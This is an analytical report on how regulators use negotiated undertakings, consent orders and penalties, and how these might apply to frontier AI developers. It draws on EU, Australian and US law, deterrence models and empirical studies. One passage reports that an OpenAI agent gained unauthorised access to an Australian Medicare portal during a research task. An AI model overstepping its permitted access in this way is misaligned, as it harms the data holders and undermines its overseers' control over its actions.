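# Negotiated undertakings and penalties as tools for governing frontier AI developers

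## The tools a regulator can choose between

A regulator that believes a technology company has broken the law can punish the company or accept a promise to behave differently. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) has done both. In August 2024 it took the social network X to the High Court for using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, X's AI model, and within days X promised the court to stop using some of those posts. Fines have taken longer, and several of the largest that the commission has imposed on technology companies since 2021 were still unpaid in April 2026 while the companies appealed.

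X's promise was an undertaking, which is a promise about future conduct that a company gives to a regulator or court, usually in return for pausing or ending the case. A penalty is money that a company must pay to the state for breaking a rule. Europeans mostly call it a fine and Americans a civil penalty. Both tools are long established in competition, consumer and privacy law but new for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California is among the first undertakings from a frontier developer, and the EU AI Act is among the first laws to set penalties for these companies. Governments need to know which tools change what a company does, how quickly, and for how long.

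### From a public pledge to a penalty

The tools form a rough scale, from promises that a company can drop at will to payments that it cannot refuse.

| Tool | Who agrees | Does the company admit guilt? | What follows a breach | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company alone | No | Bad publicity, perhaps a case for misleading the public | Nobody, as such |
| Informal agreement | Company and regulator | Rarely | The regulator opens or resumes its case | Nobody directly |
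| Enforceable undertaking (Australia) | The company offers, the regulator accepts | Usually | Court orders to comply, surrender gains or compensate | The regulator, through a court |
| Commitment decision (EU) | The company offers, the European Commission makes the offer binding | No | A fine, daily charges or a reopened case | The Commission itself |
| Consent order (US) | Company and agency | Not required | A civil penalty for each violation, and injunctions | The agency, through a court |
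| Consent judgment | The parties, with a court's approval | Usually not | Contempt of court | The authority that sued, through the court |
| Penalty after a finding of infringement | Nobody needs to | Not required | Forced collection if the company does not pay | The regulator or the state, often through a court |

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no regulator or court can enforce as such. The company chooses the wording and can later withdraw the promise. If it doesn't do what it promised, it risks its reputation and, in some countries, a lawsuit for making a misleading statement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the US consumer protection and competition agency, calls a practice deceptive if it involves a material representation likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. Advertising a safeguard that does not exist could meet that definition. But the agency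 would be suing over the misleading statement, and a developer that openly abandons its pledge has arguably misled nobody.

In an informal agreement, the company tells the regulator in a meeting or a letter that it will change its conduct, and the regulator holds off on enforcement. If the company goes back on its word, the regulator cannot enforce the agreement in court. It has to build a case on the original conduct, having lost some time.

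An enforceable undertaking closes this gap, because a statute lets the regulator go to court over the broken promise itself. The clearest version is section 87B of Australia's Competition and Consumer Act 2010. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's guidelines on the section (ACCC, 2024) explain that it has no power to make a company offer an undertaking. Its staff can discuss terms and suggest what might be acceptable, but only the Commission itself can accept. No judge has to approve the undertaking, and an Australian submission to the OECD (2016) cites a Federal Court ruling that acceptance is a matter for the regulator. The regulator also does not have to be satisfied that anyone broke the law, which the Law Council of Australia's *Update to ACCC's guidelines outlining the approach to court enforceable undertakings* (2024) identifies as one of the main clarifications in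 the latest revision.

The ACCC is stricter about admissions than its American and European counterparts. Its undertakings usually include an admission that the conduct broke the Act or likely did. It refuses terms that deny the conduct, call it accidental or stop the agency from suing later. It puts every undertaking on a public register, though it may hold back commercially sensitive terms. The company generally monitors its own compliance, but some undertakings require it to hire an independent reviewer. The company can change or withdraw an undertaking only with the ACCC's consent, which it may seek if, for example, the terms have proved impractical or its circumstances have changed materially.

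If the company breaks the undertaking, the ACCC will normally speak to it first and may then apply to the court. Under section 87B the court can order the company to comply, to pay the government up to the amount of any financial benefit it gained from the breach, and to compensate anyone who suffered a loss because of it. The court can also make any other order it considers appropriate, but the section does not mention a fine. The cap on the payment could matter a good deal for AI safety promises, because a developer that skips a test it promised to run may gain a few weeks on its competitors, and a court would struggle to put a figure on that.

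Other Australian regulators use the same form. The medicines regulator, the TGA, based its guidelines on the ACCC's. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), generally accepts undertakings from organisations that have cooperated with it, according to its *Enforceable undertakings*, and can enforce them in the federal courts, as its *Chapter 3 enforceable undertakings* describes. X's promise in Ireland was similar. X gave its undertaking to the High Court, according to The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024), and a company that breaks a promise to a court has to answer to that court.

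European competition law goes further by turning the promise into an official decision. (EU texts call the promise a "commitment" and use "undertaking" to mean a company.) Article 9 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) sets out the procedure. The European Commission first states its concerns in a preliminary assessment. The company may then offer commitments that meet those concerns, which the Commission may make binding, optionally for a fixed period. Before doing so, the Commission must publish the main content of the offer and give third parties at least a month to comment. As the European Union's *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022) explains, the Commission imposes no fine because it closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law.

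The Commission can fine a company that breaks a binding commitment up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year. To make the company comply, it can also charge up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. Under the regulation, breaking the commitment is itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission does not have to prove the infringement it originally suspected. It can also reopen the original case if the company breaks its commitment, if the facts have changed materially, or if the company supplied misleading information.

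The American consent order starts from a formal accusation. The FTC may issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has violated the law. A company that prefers to settle signs an agreement, accepts a final order and gives up its right to challenge it in court. The agency then takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before it decides whether to make the order final. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the company may state that it signs for settlement purposes only and admits no violation. The same rule allows the complaint to be used in interpreting the order, so allegations the company never admitted can still shape its duties. Breaking the order is itself an offence, with a civil penalty for each violation. The FTC has to sue to obtain the penalty, and a federal district court decides the amount.

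In a consent judgment, also called a consent decree, the two sides negotiate the terms and a court enters them as its own judgment. A company that breaches them disobeys the court and risks being held in contempt. The FTC's Division of Enforcement brings contempt and civil penalty actions to enforce court injunctions and the agency's own orders, according to the guide *The Federal Trade Commission*.

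After finding an infringement, a regulator can impose a penalty without the company's agreement. But it has to prove its case, the company can appeal, and in Ireland the fine is not due until a court confirms it. A penalty also doesn't specify what the company should do next, so the European Commission almost always adds a cease-and-desist order when it finds an infringement. The European Union concedes in its paper that such an order still leaves the company to work out how to comply.

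The scale therefore ranks the tools by how hard it is for a company to walk away, not by how much they will change its conduct. A commitment can change more of a business than a punishment does, and the EU paper notes that commitments may go beyond anything the Commission could have imposed in an infringement decision. The tools in the middle of the scale also differ between legal systems. Companies themselves offer both Australian undertakings and European commitments, but the Australian statute bases the payment for a breach on the company's gain, while the European one bases it on turnover.

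### Promises backed by threats

Regulators often combine these tools. Companies give undertakings under the threat of a penalty, and may be penalised later if they breach them. The ACCC accepts undertakings alongside payments and as part of lawsuit settlements, and it sometimes keeps investigating after accepting one. In privacy law, Meta gave Australia an enforceable undertaking to settle civil penalty proceedings over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. *First Australian privacy penalty* (2025) describes the payment involved as the country's largest ever for privacy concerns.

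The European Commission separates undertakings from penalties more sharply at first, because under EU rules a commitment decision is unsuitable where the Commission intends to impose a fine. But it can still fine a company that later breaks its commitments. Microsoft promised in 2009 to show users a screen for choosing a web browser, and in March 2013 the Commission fined it about $730 million for failing to do so. McGeown and Orologas (2013) remark in *You Made a Pledge, Then Keep Your Promise* that, until then, a casual observer could have mistaken a commitment decision for an ordinary settlement.

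All this makes it hard to tell why a company changed course after a settlement. It may have been responding to the written promise, the lawsuit behind it, or the sum it expected to pay if it lost.

Orders imposed without a company's agreement form a separate category, which includes bans, injunctions and interim measures. Unlike penalties, they direct the company's conduct. The FTC can ask a court for an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. Under the Council of the European Union's competition regulation, the Commission can order interim measures if the matter is urgent, the harm to competition could be serious and irreparable, and there is a prima facie case. Irish law lets the Data Protection Commission ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of personal data. X made its promise while facing such an application,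 and much of the effect of these orders probably comes from companies making promises to avoid them.

### What regulators want frontier developers to change

Regulators make demands about how frontier developers use data, test, contain and release their models, and report incidents. The complaint against X was about data, as is a dispute in Australia. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government has refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law and told them to negotiate licences. The OpenAI breach raised the issues of containment and reporting. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. OpenAI has said it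 learned of this only in August, and the government did not hear of it until September. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the decision to notify was at their own discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. The government now plans a regulator to oversee security from development to deployment. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The bill is due in parliament in 2027.

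### What counts as changed behaviour

A tool has changed a company's behaviour if the company made a lasting, observable change to a product, or to how it trains, tests or releases its models, that it probably would not have made without the tool. Payments, new written policies and press statements are not enough on their own, because a company can do all of these and still run the same product in the same way.

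The hardest thing to establish is what the company would have done without the regulator's intervention, because nobody can observe it directly. One clue is where the company changes its practice. If it does so only within the regulator's reach, it is probably responding to the regulator. X's undertaking, for example, covered the posts of users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, where the Irish regulator has authority. A change that a company makes everywhere, or had announced before the case began, is weaker evidence of the regulator's influence. How long a change lasts is easier to judge, but takes time to observe. If a safeguard disappears when an order expires, the order still changed behaviour while it ran. That may be enough if the danger was temporary, but not if it has grown in the meantime.

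OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach shows how hard the test is to meet. In October 2026 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training at once if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to (Xinhua, *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). This is the right sort of change because it affects how OpenAI trains and contains its models. But the evidence for it is an executive's statement, made within weeks of the breach becoming public. No undertaking or penalty required the change, and OpenAI had its own reasons to tighten control over an agent that had broken into a government website.

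## Why a fine or a promise should change behaviour, and what studies find

Economists who study enforcement usually start by assuming that a company breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it loses. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) applied that assumption to offences of every kind, from robbery to tax evasion, and later models of fines and settlements build on it.

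### When a penalty deters

Becker gives the value of an offence to the offender as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction, and U is how much the offender values a given sum. For a company that cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − pf, so the offence is profitable if Y is larger than pf. A €10 million fine with a one-in-five chance of conviction therefore deters such a company only if it stands to gain less than €2 million.

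Companies usually pay fines long after the offence and have the use of the money in the meantime. Suppose that a regulator imposes a penalty F with probability p, that the company pays it after t years, and that the company discounts future money at a rate of r a year. The penalty deters if

pF / (1 + r)^t > g

where g is the company's gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion skips a legally required safety test to release a model early. All the inputs are illustrative. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, as under the EU AI Act, or €600 million. The developer puts its chance of ever paying at 0.3, expects the case to last six years, and discounts at 8 per cent. The expected fine is €600 million times 0.3, or €180 million. Dividing that by 1.08 to the sixth power (about 1.59) gives an expected penalty of about €113 million in today's money.

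An annual turnover of €20 billion is about €385 million a week. If the early release raised revenue by a tenth for three weeks, it would bring in about €115 million, slightly more than the expected penalty. Some of that would be spent on computing, but customers who signed up in those weeks might stay for years.

| Change to the example | Expected penalty today |
|---|---|
| None | €113 million |
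| Probability doubles to 0.6 | €227 million |
| Cap doubles to 6 per cent of turnover | €227 million |
| Delay halves to three years | €143 million |
| No delay at all | €180 million |
| Discount rate halves to 4 per cent | €142 million |

The probability of a fine and its size count equally in the formula, and both count for more than delay. Only legislators can raise the cap on fines, but a regulator can influence the probability, which has a lot of room to rise. *Data Protection Day*, by noyb, a campaign group that brings privacy complaints, puts the share of EU data protection cases that end in a fine at 1.3 per cent. At that probability, the expected penalty in the example drops to about €5 million. This estimate is probably too low, since many of those cases will have been small complaints and a regulator would presumably take more trouble over a frontier developer.

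The probability that a company pays a fine depends on whether the regulator notices the breach, proves it, and successfully defends the fine on appeal. According to the law firm CMS, a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and sent the matter back to the regulator. CMS also puts the average GDPR fine at about €2.28 million, even though a few very large fines raise the average, so a company that assumes it will face the maximum is being pessimistic.

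Delay matters more when the company keeps profiting from the breach while the case goes on. Polo and Rey (2022), in *Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments*, therefore treat the real sanction as the fine minus the profit the company earned in the meantime. Suppose the developer in the example skips the test for every model, saves the same amount each year, and stops after six years whether or not it loses the case. It profits from the breach if it saves more than about €25 million a year. Doubling the probability of a fine raises this break-even point to €49 million, while halving the delay raises it to €55 million. A regulator therefore gains most from a higher chance of conviction when the breach is a single early release, but may gain more from speed when the breach pays year after year.

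The effect of a fine also depends on how a company feels about risk. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. A cautious company would respond more to a larger fine than to a higher chance of conviction, and a company indifferent to risk would respond equally to both. Nobody knows which description fits frontier developers, though companies that have staked billions on unproven technology may not be cautious.

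### What each side trades in an undertaking

If the regulator accepts an undertaking instead, it gets a result sooner and saves staff for other cases. The company avoids the fine, the publicity of a finding of guilt and, in competition law, the damages claims that tend to follow one. Gautier and Petit (2018), in *Optimal enforcement of competition policy*, report that some practitioners call this a "win-win", but also that one commitment case, Rio Tinto, took almost five years, so undertakings don't always save time.

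Much of the harm from settling a case with commitments falls on people outside the settlement. Victims who want compensation have to prove the infringement themselves. Courts also get fewer chances to settle what the law means. Bruegel's *Commitments or prohibition?* (2014) points out that judges are unlikely to review commitments because companies volunteer them. That would be a loss in AI law, where almost every important term is still untested. Other companies also learn that if they are caught, they will only have to promise to stop.

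Choné, Souam and Vialfont (2012), in *Commitments in Antitrust*, model this last cost. A company can adopt a practice that raises its profit by Δ in each of three periods. In the second period the authority detects the practice with probability α, and in the third it wins at trial with probability β, fines the company F and orders it to stop. With only trials available, the company obeys the law if

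Δ ≤ δ₃αβF / (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃(1 − αβ))

where the δs are the weights of the three periods. The top line is the expected fine. The bottom line counts the periods in which the company can expect to keep its profit.

For example, suppose the three periods count equally, α is 0.5, β is 0.6 and F is €600 million. A company that would gain less than about €67 million per period from breaking the rule obeys it. One that would gain more than about €257 million breaks the rule and, if caught, goes to trial. A company in between also breaks the rule but, if caught, would rather promise to stop in exchange for not being fined than go to trial.

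Now suppose that the authority in the model always accepts such promises. The companies in the middle group settle, which ends the harm one period earlier and removes the 40 per cent chance that a guilty company wins at trial. But the fine no longer deters the companies that used to obey, because they can break the rule, keep the profit until someone notices, and then stop.

An authority might avoid this by announcing that it will settle only some cases. Choné, Souam and Vialfont (2014), in *On the optimal use of commitment decisions under European competition law*, find that such a policy is generally unenforceable unless companies believe the announcement before they decide how to behave. Once a case is open, the authority can no longer deter that breach, and a quick settlement may look better than the trial it had threatened.

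Choné and colleagues assume that a commitment ends the practice. Gautier and Petit let the terms vary, which is closer to how negotiations go. In their model, the company knows whether it has done major or minor harm, but the authority doesn't. If the authority wants every company to settle, it has to accept terms mild enough for a company that has done little harm, and the worst offenders get the same terms. It can instead settle only with companies that offer strong remedies and prosecute the others. This works if the authority would probably win in court. If it would probably lose, the threat of prosecution is ineffective, and Gautier and Petit recommend using the infringement procedure throughout, even though it is expensive.

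Frontier AI looks like a hard case on both counts. A developer knows much more than any regulator about what its unreleased models can do, so the regulator would find it difficult to tell a strong offer from a weak one. The regulator would also be enforcing new laws that no judge has interpreted, so neither side could be confident of the result in court.

Who writes the terms also matters. In Polo and Rey's model, the company proposes the commitments, and in one kind of equilibrium it offers the least the authority will accept. They conclude that commitments weaken enforcement when the conduct is probably harmful, and that the effect is more mixed when harm is less likely.

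The oldest of these arguments comes from private lawsuits. *The deterrent effects of settlements and trials* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1988) was the first paper to examine how settlement can weaken deterrence by reducing what defendants pay, according to *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026). Polinsky and Rubinfeld found that it could even be worthwhile for the state to forbid some settlements. Shavell adds that settlement can also strengthen deterrence. Suppose a victim has suffered $100,000 of harm, and would have to spend $45,000 preparing a case and another $60,000 on a trial. Suing all the way to judgment would lose money. But once the victim has spent the $45,000, they can credibly threaten a trial, and the defendant, who would face $65,000 in trial costs on top of the damages, might settle for $90,000. Without the option to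 settle, the victim would never have started a case, and the defendant would have had no reason to be careful.

Shavell's model is about victims who sue for money, whereas regulators usually don't keep what they collect, but limited staff constrains regulators in much the same way. If an agency has enough staff for either two trials or ten settlements a year, a company may have more to fear from the settlements, provided their terms are burdensome. In the deterrence formula, the agency would be trading a smaller penalty (F) for a higher probability of imposing one (p).

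### Starting with persuasion and escalating

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining the tools in an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and advice. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. Most cases should end near the base, and the regulator can move back down if the company starts to cooperate.

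The argument for starting softly is that companies break rules for different reasons. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) distinguishes companies that lack information, which may only need guidance, from well-informed companies with bad intentions, which need the threat of high penalties. A regulator often can't tell them apart at the start, but under the pyramid it doesn't have to, because it learns something about a company from how it reacts to the first request. The same work repeats a warning from environmental law that very low fines can lead polluters to conclude they can afford to break the rule.

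The main objection is that a company has little reason to cooperate at the base of the scheme if it doubts that the regulator would ever use the sanctions at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted this, and argued that regulators can rely on persuasion only if they hold a severe sanction in reserve. For a frontier developer, the equivalent of losing a licence would be an order to withdraw a model or stop training one. A government may hesitate to do this if its own departments and thousands of businesses rely on the model, or if it thinks a foreign rival would benefit, and the developer can anticipate that hesitation.

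Escalation also takes time. A regulator can usually wait to see how a factory responds to a warning, because the factory will be doing much the same thing next year, but an AI developer may have released two more models by then.

### Harms that a fine cannot price

In Becker's model, catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are neutral about risk, a government could therefore cut the chance of conviction almost to zero, raise the fine to match, and deter as many offences for less money. Becker suggests that one reason this might fail is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. A more basic obstacle with companies is that the state can't collect more than a company owns, and the law usually caps the fine far below that.

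A developer worth €50 billion might consider a security shortcut that saves €100 million but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing society €1 trillion. The expected harm is €1 billion, ten times the saving. But even if the state were certain to take everything the company owned after a disaster, the company's expected loss would be only €50 million, half of what the shortcut saves. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A larger fine makes no difference to it because it already stands to lose everything it owns.

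Fines can't undo some harms. If someone steals a model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned, the developer can't get every copy back. Even a fine that fully reflected the damage would help only by deterring companies beforehand, and it wouldn't deter a company that had misjudged the danger in good faith.

Undertakings have an advantage here, because a regulator can use one to require a test or a delay before release, without waiting for the harm or putting a price on it. The advantage shrinks if the only sanction for breaking the undertaking is a financial penalty, because a developer that would accept a fine for a dangerous release would also accept one for a broken promise. For harms of this size, regulators probably need the power to stop the conduct, through an injunction or a court's contempt powers, and someone who can notice the breach before the release.

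### What studies across many companies find

The evidence is less clear than the theory. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of whether laws, punishments and regulatory policies such as inspections reduce offending by companies and their staff. Of the interventions studied singly, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and the results varied with the type of study. Combinations of interventions had a consistent effect. They recommend regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element, and conclude that a mixture of tools will probably have the most effect.

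*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and longer review by the same team, gives detailed figures. These are the main ones for companies. A positive number means less offending, and where the range includes zero, chance could explain the result. The correlations and the group comparisons are on different scales.

| Intervention | Type of result | Number of results | Average effect | 95 per cent range |
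|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Correlation at one point in time | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punishment | Correlation over time | 2 | −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation at one point in time | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Comparison of groups at one point in time | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several tools together | Correlation at one point in time | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

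The effect of regulatory policy is large or slightly negative depending on how researchers measured it, so the finding gives regulators little guidance. The evidence that combining tools works better than punishment alone is also weak. The average for combinations, 0.114, is only a little above the 0.083 for punishment alone, and the two ranges overlap almost entirely. One result is statistically significant and the other narrowly misses, but that doesn't establish that combinations work better.

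CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department web page that relies on the 2014 review, rates these strategies "Ineffective". That is also too strong, because a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in so few studies. But Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages. Most of their results (78 per cent) came from the United States.

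Other researchers disagree about how far to trust this work. A catalogue of evidence on the rule of law gives a confidence rating of "High" to the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues but "Low" to the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues. In *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), Braithwaite called the team "diligent and systematic" but noted the limits of many of the underlying studies. The team later used its own data to argue, in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), that averaging results is problematic when the subject is as loosely defined as corporate crime. A single average across price-fixing, pollution and unsafe workplaces may not accurately describe the results for any of them.

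Studies of one industry avoid that problem. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward examined water pollution by American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005). They found that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, because other mills saw the fine and took more care. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

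If that holds elsewhere, a study that follows only the fined company will miss most of the benefit. Data protection professionals describe something similar. In noyb's *DPO survey* from 2023, 67.4 per cent said that a fine on their own company would influence its decision makers to comply more, and 61.5 per cent said so of fines on other organisations. These are opinions, and noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, but the two figures are notably close. Regulators may find it harder to build a reputation for enforcement among frontier developers. A state regulator with dozens of mills to oversee has many chances to show that it will penalise violations, while a regulator of a handful of AI companies might impose one large fine in several years.

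### Whether GDPR fines changed websites

The best recent test of penalties on digital companies concerns cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept online tracking. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct 11,364 websites in 30 European countries at 25 points between 2018 and 2024. It judged compliance mainly by whether a banner let visitors refuse tracking as easily as accept it. Compliance rose from 2.94 per cent to 30.66 per cent, and it was higher in countries whose regulators had been more active in issuing guidance and taking action.

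The study also describes a case where the link is easier to see. In December 2021 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google and Meta because their banners had no "reject" button beside the "accept" button. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France. But the CNIL had combined the fines with an order to fix the banners within three months or pay €100,000 for each day of delay, and either the fines or the order alone might have been enough to prompt the changes.

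There are reasons for caution. One of the researchers works at the CNIL, and the software found only about half of the banners that people found by hand. Guidance and enforcement tended to go together, so the correlation can't separate the effect of punishing companies from that of explaining the rule to them. After six years, most of the banners still failed the test.

Most of the improvement came from website owners, who must obtain valid consent, which suggests that liability mattered. Many websites buy their banners from specialist suppliers, and regulators had paid these suppliers little attention. Dimova and colleagues had expected the suppliers to converge on compliant designs, but banners from one popular supplier had a reject button on 55 per cent of pages, and those from another on 13 per cent. The researchers now recommend overseeing suppliers too.

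In one comparison between countries, what the law required may have affected online tracking at least as much as how often anyone was fined. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 popular websites from ten countries and found 50.5 per cent fewer connections to trackers, on average, from the EU countries than from the others. EU authorities had by then issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. The difference is consistent with fines working, but tracking was heaviest in Australia and California, where the researchers rate enforcement as medium, and generally lighter in countries that require consent in advance, including several with almost no enforcement.

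When researchers do construct a comparison group, the effect shrinks. Lukic, Miller and Skiera followed 718 websites from April 2018 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with those outside it. Tracking increased in both groups. Websites that complied used an average of 12 tracking providers, compared with an estimated 13 without the GDPR. A summary of the study, Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, says only that fines "might have played a role". The study period ended before most of the largest GDPR fines, so it provides little evidence about their effects.

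Researchers have also tried to measure the effect of enforcement by comparing countries that began enforcing the GDPR earlier with those that began later. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compares website visits in the two groups. Visits fell in both, and in the later group they began to fall before its regulators took any action. After 18 months the two groups had converged, and the study does not attribute the change to enforcement. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, lists the general obstacles to such research, including the lack of a suitable control group and uneven compliance and enforcement.

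### Why settled and fined companies are hard to compare

Comparing how many companies break the law again after an undertaking and after a fine would be a misleading way to judge which works better, because regulators don't choose between the two at random. They may, like Australia's privacy regulator, favour undertakings for companies that have cooperated.

Suppose a regulator has 100 cases. Sixty of the companies are willing to comply, and 90 per cent of them will behave well afterwards whatever the regulator does. The other forty are unwilling, and only 30 per cent of them will behave well. If the regulator takes undertakings from the willing companies and fines the rest, undertakings will appear to succeed 90 per cent of the time and fines 30 per cent, even though neither has changed how any company behaves.

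The bias could also go in the opposite direction. In the model by Choné and colleagues, companies with modest gains settle and those with the most to gain from the practice go to trial, so the harder cases would be the ones fined. Under Gautier and Petit's selective policy, the authority settles with companies that have done major harm and prosecutes those that have done little, so the harder cases are settled. A researcher who doesn't know how the regulator picked its cases can't tell which way to correct the figures.

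Under a deferred prosecution agreement in the United States, prosecutors file charges but put the case on hold while the company keeps its promises. In 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had already made one with the Justice Department. Critics can reasonably call that a poor record, though the figure is a share of settlements and doesn't measure how many settling companies offend again. Large companies also have more employees who might break the law and more investigators watching them, so they would probably reach repeated settlements even if every agreement had done some good.

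Researchers can compare the tools better when the choice between them has nothing to do with the company. For example, a regulator might change its settlement policy on a fixed date, assign inspections by lottery, or use a size threshold, which lets researchers compare companies just above and just below it. These methods need many similar cases, and there are only a few frontier developers, so the evidence about them will have to come mostly from following individual companies closely.

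## Consent orders in the United States: the FTC and the state attorneys general

The Federal Trade Commission enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices in almost every industry, including AI. A company that breaks the ban for the first time generally owes no civil penalty, which is largely why the FTC relies on consent orders.

### How an order creates a rule that the FTC can enforce with fines

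Some statutes, however, carry penalties from the first breach. The most important for technology companies is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which limits the data that websites collect from children under 13. The FTC can also seek penalties for a first breach of Section 5 if it proves that the company knew its conduct was illegal and if an earlier FTC order had declared such conduct unfair or deceptive. But according to the National Law Review, a consent order doesn't count as the earlier order. The FTC settles most of its technology cases, so it has few litigated orders it can use for this purpose.

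For decades the agency had another way to obtain money. Section 13(b) of the Act lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, and courts used to order refunds as well. Mintz's *Show Me the Money* (2026) reports that the FTC recovered and refunded $11.2 billion through this section between 2016 and 2020. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender, that the section does not authorise such payments. As an interview on JD Supra describes the Court's reasoning, the FTC can still use Section 13(b) to stop the conduct, but to get money it must first go through its own administrative procedure and then sue under Section 19. In that suit it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is easier to show for a scam than for a confusing privacy setting or an untested AI product.

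A consent order avoids the problem in two steps. First the company settles, usually without paying anything, and accepts specific duties. If it later breaks one, the FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to Mintz.

The maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If a company fails to do something the order requires, each day counts as a separate violation, so the maximum is about $19.4 million a year. If each deceived user counts as a violation, the maximum for a service that deceived 100 million users would be $5.3 trillion, which is too large to be a useful guide. Judges therefore choose a figure far below the maximum, after weighing the harm, the company's good or bad faith, what it gained and what it can afford. In a settlement, the two sides negotiate a penalty based on what a judge might have imposed.

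Most orders last 20 years. An order in a privacy case typically forbids the company from misleading users about their data and requires a written privacy or security programme, regular reports to the FTC, and an assessment every two years by an outside firm, which the company usually hires and pays.

Businesses defend the lack of fines for first offences as fair. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Proportionality and Due Process* urges Congress not to let the FTC fine first-time violators of Section 5, and says that penalties are meant for clear, well-defined violations. The argument has some force, because "unfair" and "deceptive" are vague and a company may not know in advance how the FTC will apply them to a new product. But exempting first offences sets their penalty at zero in the deterrence formula. A developer that has never signed an order has little to fear from Section 5 except bad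 publicity, legal costs and the order itself.

### Facebook's first order

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is the longest-running test of this system. In November 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making that information public. Facebook settled without paying anything. The order, which became final in August 2012, prohibited misleading statements about privacy and required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and hire outside assessors for the next 20 years.

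The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had started breaking the order within months. At the time, an app could collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. Facebook added a warning about this to its main privacy page in May 2012, but removed it four months after the order became final and went on sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop giving developers data about users' friends, but it privately gave existing apps another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018. Facebook also let developers onto its platform without screening them, and allegedly enforced its rules against them partly according to how much money they brought in.

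The FTC brought no charges against Facebook during those years. It announced an investigation in March 2018, after newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica held data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The outside assessors had raised no alarm before then. The order allowed the FTC to punish a breach but didn't make the agency more likely to detect one.

### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, which the FTC called almost 20 times the largest privacy or data security penalty previously imposed anywhere. The 2012 order made this possible, because most of the same conduct would otherwise have been a first offence under Section 5, which carries no penalty.

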